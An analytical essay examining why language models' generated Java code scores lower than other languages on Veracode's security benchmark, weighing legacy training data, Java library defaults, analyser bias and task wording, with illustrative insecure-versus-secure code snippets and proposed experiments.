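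Models sometimes use outdated Java. According to Livshits, Kharma and colleagues found that many models ignore security features of Java 17 and use older or insecure practices instead. *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 48 Java tasks involving security interfaces, the ready-made functions for jobs such as encryption and login. Google had replaced Android's old interface for fingerprint login in 2018, about three years before GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. GPT-4 produced 31 working fingerprint programs, a small sample, and only about 30% of them used the new interface. Most of the others used the old one.

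The age of the surrounding code matters too. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024), which did not study Java, had models complete functions that originally used either an outdated interface or its replacement. The models chose the outdated interface in 70–90% of completions when the original function had used it, but in only 9–18% when the original had used the replacement. If Veracode's Java tasks look older than its Python tasks, models may write older Java for them.

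Mousavi and colleagues also reported that GPT-4's mistakes were about as common as people's. About 62% of its programs that used Java's cryptography interface misused it, and an earlier study of more than 2,000 Java projects on GitHub had found misuse in 64% of uses. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of programs and the second is a share of uses. Other estimates for human code are much higher. *LLM Security Guard for Code* (2024) cites an analysis of 489 open-source Java projects in which 85% of the cryptography interfaces were misused.

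Newer models do better on the same tasks. Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, repeated the 36 tasks that need only Java's built-in interfaces. GPT-4 had misused the interfaces in roughly two thirds of its programs. GPT-5.5, with reasoning off, misused them in 36.6% of valid programs, and the older Llama 3.3 70B in 58.5%. The comparison with GPT-4 is approximate because Lu and colleagues worded their prompts differently and did their own manual review. Still, the results suggest that models can improve despite the large amount of old Java code.

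GPT-5.5 also seems able to write the safe versions. When Lu and colleagues added an instruction to write secure, modern code and avoid outdated algorithms, its misuse rate fell by 18.9 percentage points, to about 18%, while Llama's fell by only 5.2 points. When they instead gave GPT-5.5 descriptions of known mistakes, they found no misuse in 1,016 valid programs, though these were the same mistakes they checked for.

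This fits the idea that models have learned both old and new Java and write the old by default. Lu and colleagues offer another interpretation, that the task descriptions don't state security requirements. Many of the mistakes involve passwords and keys, and the prompt asks for a complete program that can test itself. Such a program needs a password for its test, so a model might write one into the code regardless of what it learned from old projects.

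None of these studies tested the same tasks in another language, so they show that generated Java is often insecure but not that it is less secure than generated C#.

### What Java's libraries make easy

C# is a useful comparison because it resembles Java in many ways. Both are compiled, memory-safe languages that companies use for large web applications.

For database queries, Java has two classes. `Statement` sends a finished command, and `PreparedStatement` keeps the input separate:

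```java
// insecure
Statement st = conn.createStatement();
ResultSet rows = st.executeQuery("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'");

// secure
PreparedStatement ps = conn.prepareStatement("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?");
ps.setString(1, name);
ResultSet rows = ps.executeQuery();
```

The secure version takes one more line, but so does the secure version in C#:

```csharp
var cmd = new SqlCommand("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = @name", conn);
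cmd.Parameters.AddWithValue("@name", name);
```

Neither language makes the secure version the default, so this difference in length can't explain why many models do worse on SQL injection in Java.

Cryptography is different. A Java program can request the AES algorithm without saying how to apply it to a long message:

```java
Cipher c = Cipher.getInstance("AES");                 // uses ECB mode
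Cipher c = Cipher.getInstance("AES/GCM/NoPadding");   // a safer mode
```

As Mousavi and colleagues point out, Java defaults to ECB for AES, which encrypts each block of data separately. Identical blocks produce identical output, which can reveal patterns in the message. In C#, `Aes.Create()` defaults to CBC, which avoids this flaw but doesn't detect tampering.

In Mousavi and colleagues' tests, most of GPT-4's programs for general symmetric encryption used ECB, and none of them was secure. Java's default can't be the only cause, because their printed example explicitly specifies `AES/ECB/PKCS5Padding`, perhaps because that mode was common in the model's training data. How much ECB affects Java's score also depends on whether Veracode's analyser treats the mode as weak cryptography, since the AES algorithm itself is sound.

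For web pages, a Java servlet (a class that answers web requests) sends text exactly as the program supplies it:

```java
response.getWriter().println("<p>Hello, " + name + "</p>");
```

Java's standard library has no function for escaping HTML, so programmers usually add an outside library, such as the OWASP Java Encoder. C# has `WebUtility.HtmlEncode` built in, and its usual page templates escape values automatically. But the missing function can't by itself explain Java's low score, because JavaScript's standard library has no such function either, and JavaScript scored 57%.

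Two other insecure defaults are well known in Java. An XML file can refer to an external entity, such as a file on the server, whose contents the parser then inserts. Java's usual parser loads such entities unless the program forbids it:

```java
DocumentBuilderFactory f = DocumentBuilderFactory.newInstance();
f.setAttribute(XMLConstants.ACCESS_EXTERNAL_DTD, "");   // blocks external entities
Document doc = f.newDocumentBuilder().parse(input);
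```

Java's built-in way of rebuilding stored objects is also risky. The following line can create an object of almost any class available to the program, and attackers can combine such classes to run commands:

```java
Object data = new ObjectInputStream(input).readObject();
```

Microsoft has changed both defaults in .NET, the platform for C#. The table compares the two languages.

| Operation | Java | C# on current .NET | In Veracode's tests? |
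|---|---|---|---|
| Query a database | Secure and insecure forms both available | Same | Yes |
| Encrypt with AES, no mode given | ECB | CBC | Possibly |
| Put text on a web page | No built-in escaping function | Built-in function, and templates escape automatically | Yes |
| Read XML | Loads external entities | Doesn't load them | No |
| Rebuild stored objects | Accepts almost any class | Microsoft has disabled the equivalent, `BinaryFormatter` | No |

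Java's libraries are clearly less safe than C#'s, but the differences are clearest in operations that Veracode doesn't test, such as XML and deserialization. A benchmark that included these would probably put Java further behind C#. In Veracode's tests, the libraries could lower Java's results for cryptography and perhaps cross-site scripting.

### Which weaknesses appear in ordinary Java tasks

In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) of Sonar examined Java that five models wrote for 4,442 tasks, most of them not designed to provoke security mistakes. They checked the code with about 550 rules in the company's analyser, SonarQube, and found between 67 and 141 vulnerabilities in each model's code.

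| Type of vulnerability | Share of each model's vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Path traversal and injection | 27–34% |
| Weak or badly configured cryptography | 20–25% |
| Passwords and keys written into the code | 10–30% |
| XML parsers that load external entities | 6–20% |
| Missing certificate checks | 0–4% |

The XML results support the idea that Java's defaults matter, because a model can introduce this weakness just by creating a parser with its default settings. Sabra and colleagues suggest that training data is the most plausible source of the vulnerabilities, since all five models produced similar ones. But the models also used the same Java libraries, so the similar mistakes could come from either the training data or the libraries.

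In their results, deprecated Java interfaces, those whose developers advise against using them, appeared only about three times per hundred tasks. This isn't strong evidence against the legacy-code explanation, because `Statement` and many other risky classes aren't deprecated, so a model could write 1999-style Java without using any deprecated interfaces.

Vulnerabilities made up only about 2% of the issues that SonarQube found, but this doesn't contradict the failure rate of about 70% in Veracode's tests, because the 2% is a share of issues rather than of programs. Between 90% and 93% of the issues were code smells, such as unused code. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, produced 141 vulnerabilities among 7,225 issues (2.0%), and its rate per hundred tasks was 3.2 vulnerabilities.

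Most of the tasks also gave the models little opportunity to write a vulnerability, while every Veracode task involves a security-relevant choice. Both results could therefore be true of the same model. In a hypothetical example, 50 of a model's programs perform a security-relevant operation, and 35 of those do so insecurely, with one vulnerability each. If an analyser finds 1,750 issues in all the model's programs, vulnerabilities are 35/1,750 = 2% of the issues, but the failure rate on the security-relevant programs is 35/50 = 70%.

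### Is the analyser harder on Java?

An analyser could make Java look worse by flagging harmless Java code or by missing weaknesses in the other languages. Let $p$ be the true share of secure samples, $f$ the share of secure samples that the analyser wrongly flags, and $r$ its recall. The measured pass rate is then

$$p(1-f) + (1-p)(1-r).$$

If code in all four languages were equally secure, analyser errors would have to explain why Java scored 29% in spring 2026 while the other languages averaged 59%. If the true score were 59%, the analyser would have to wrongly flag at least 51% of the secure Java samples, because $0.59 \times (1 - 0.51) \approx 0.29$. If it were 29%, the analyser would have to miss at least 42% of the insecure samples in the other languages, because $0.29 + 0.71 \times 0.42 \approx 0.59$. Smaller errors of both kinds could also produce the gap, but Veracode says its analyser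 is highly accurate on these weaknesses.

There is some evidence that the analyser's rules are uneven across languages, mostly for log injection. An analyser has to know which functions make input safe. Veracode's *Supported Python cleansing functions* includes `repr()` and `encode()` for log injection and `html.escape()` for cross-site scripting, all built into Python. For Java logs, Veracode's *How to Fix CWE 117 Improper Output Neutralization for Logs* suggests functions from the outside libraries ESAPI and OWASP Java Encoder. For web pages, Veracode's *Supported Java cleansing functions* includes several from outside Java's standard library, such as Google's `SafeHtmlUtils`.

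A model can write its own fix, but the analyser may still flag the code. Veracode's *About custom cleansers* acknowledges this problem for libraries that large companies write for themselves. On Veracode's forum, a user called DBaffour435534 reported that the analyser still flagged log injection after he had written a method to remove line breaks. Veracode replied that such a method helps, but that someone has to mark the finding as resolved by hand. Yet *Log Injection*, from the documentation of the rival analyser CodeQL, recommends removing line breaks with Java's ordinary `replace` function. CodeQL rates the precision of its Java check for log injection as only medium.

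A log message can be harmless even if the program doesn't sanitize it, because the logging system may encode line breaks itself. A reader commenting on a Software Engineering Institute coding rule argues that the logging system should do this, because it handles the log's format. An analyser that examines only one function can't check whether the logging system does.

The analyser has been too lenient with C# as well. Another forum user, DJ, noticed that Veracode accepted a .NET function as a fix for log injection even though the function leaves line breaks in place. Veracode agreed and changed its analyser.

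These cases could affect the ranking, but log injection and cross-site scripting together account for only about 9 of the 30 points between Java and the other languages. A false alarm seems less likely for SQL injection, because an analyser can easily recognise a `PreparedStatement` with a fixed command.

Another way to test for bias is to look at what the same analyser finds in human-written code. Veracode's *Security Flaw Heat Map* gives the share of scanned applications with at least one flaw of each type. The figures come from Volume 12 of the company's *State of Software Security*, with data up to 2022, so most of the applications predate AI coding assistants.

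| Type of flaw | Java | .NET | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 22.5% | 22.3% | 38.0% |
| Cryptography | 49.6% | 46.6% | 31.0% |
| Line-break injection, including log injection | about 65% | 30.0% | 43.8% |
| SQL injection | below 14.7% | 11.8% | below 6.8% |

(The map shows ten types of flaw per language, apparently the most common. SQL injection isn't among the ten for Java or JavaScript, so it must be rarer there than the last type shown.)

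Java and .NET are nearly equal except on line-break injection. If the analyser generally flagged Java code much more readily, it should also have found more flaws of the other three types in Java applications, unless Java programmers really made fewer mistakes. The map also weakens the legacy-code explanation, since it shows little sign that people write worse database or encryption code in Java than in .NET. But these applications belong to companies that pay for security scans, and the public code that models learn from may be worse.

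The large difference in line-break injection could come from how much the applications log. If each log message has a 2% chance of containing the flaw, an application with $n$ messages has at least one flaw with probability $1 - 0.98^n$. That is 30% for 18 messages and 64% for 50. So these figures could arise even if programmers were equally careful in both languages and the analyser was equally strict.

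Veracode's *2024 State of Software Security Language Snapshot* doesn't show consistently that Java has more old, insecure code than C#. About 45% of the flaws in companies' own Java code remained for a year or more, compared with 36% in .NET and 31% in JavaScript. But two thirds of .NET applications more than a year old had flaws that had remained for over a year, compared with 37% of Java applications.

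### Did Java get harder tasks?

Veracode wrote only five Java tasks for each weakness, so Java might have received harder ones by chance, but a rough calculation suggests that this is possible but unlikely. In spring 2026, models passed about 84% of the tasks on SQL injection and cryptography and 14% of those on cross-site scripting and log injection. Chance has the largest effect if, on each task, either every model passes or every model fails. In that case, a language with ten random tasks from each pair of weaknesses would pass six or fewer of the 20, roughly Java's result, about 2% of the time. With four languages, the chance that at least one does so badly is about 7%.

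A consistent difference in how Veracode wrote the tasks is a more serious possibility. In its Python example, the function has already created a `cursor` object when the model takes over. A cursor can run both secure and insecure queries, so the model still has a free choice. A direct Java equivalent might look like this:

```java
Connection conn = DriverManager.getConnection(url);
Statement st = conn.createStatement();
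// todo: get all columns from the 'users' table where the 'id' matches
```

Here the function has already created a `Statement`, which can't take parameters. To write a secure query, the model has to ignore it and create a `PreparedStatement`. If some of Veracode's Java tasks have this form, models would do worse on SQL injection in Java even if they had learned to write secure queries equally well in both languages.

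Models sometimes use `PreparedStatement` without being asked for secure code, as o4-mini did in the newsletter function in Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues' four-language study. The six types of weakness the study lists for Java don't include SQL injection and make up 94.1% of the Java findings, so SQL injection can account for at most 5.9%, compared with 7.2% in Python. These shares don't measure how often the models' queries were insecure, but the study gives no sign that SQL injection is a particular problem in Java.

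Java's lack of a built-in escaping function could also affect which answers Veracode counts. If a model uses the OWASP encoder and the test system doesn't have it installed, the Java program won't compile, so Veracode won't include it in the security results. A Python program with a missing library would still pass a syntax check. Some of the most secure Java answers might therefore be missing from the results.

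This effect can't explain the whole gap for recent models. They produce valid code in more than 95% of cases, so the code for at most about 4 of the 80 tasks fails to compile. Even if all four were secure Java answers, counting them would raise Java's score only from about 30% to 44%.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The easiest step would be for Veracode to publish the results for each of its 80 tasks. If models failed nearly all the Java SQL injection tasks that start with a `Statement` but passed the others, the wording of the tasks would be the likely cause. Researchers could then remove the `Statement` from those tasks and run them again. They could also translate all 80 tasks into all four languages. If Java still scored about 30 points lower, neither luck nor unusually hard Java tasks could be the reason.

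To check the analyser, researchers could run security tests on Veracode's existing samples in Java and the other languages. They would send input such as `' OR '1'='1` to database functions, line breaks to functions that write logs, and scripts to functions that build web pages. They would have to review the cryptography by hand. If the attacks worked on about 70% of the Java samples and 40% of the others, the analyser would be right about the gap. If they worked equally often, the gap would come from the analyser's rules.

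The effect of the libraries is harder to isolate, but researchers could test it by adding a small class to each Java task, with one function that escapes HTML and another that encrypts with AES in a safe mode. They could give a matching set of C# tasks a class with Java's defaults. If Java's scores for cryptography and cross-site scripting moved closer to C#'s in the first set, and C#'s fell in the second, the libraries would be part of the cause. Scores for SQL injection should hardly change in either set.

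A quick way to test the legacy-code explanation would be to ask a model for the same program in Java 8 and in Java 21. Lu and colleagues asked only for Java 8, which may have encouraged older coding practices. A better test would be to train two small models from scratch on equal amounts of Java code, one on files written before 2010 and the other on files written after 2018. The researchers would have to date each file by its first appearance anywhere, because a recent project can contain copies of old code.

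If the model trained on old code wrote more insecure programs, the cause could be something other than insecure examples, such as less variety in the old code. To test this, the researchers could train a third model on the old code after repairing its insecure database queries. If this model wrote secure queries as often as the one trained on recent code, the insecure examples would be the cause. Repeating the experiment with C# would show whether old code is a bigger problem in Java, as Veracode's explanation requires.
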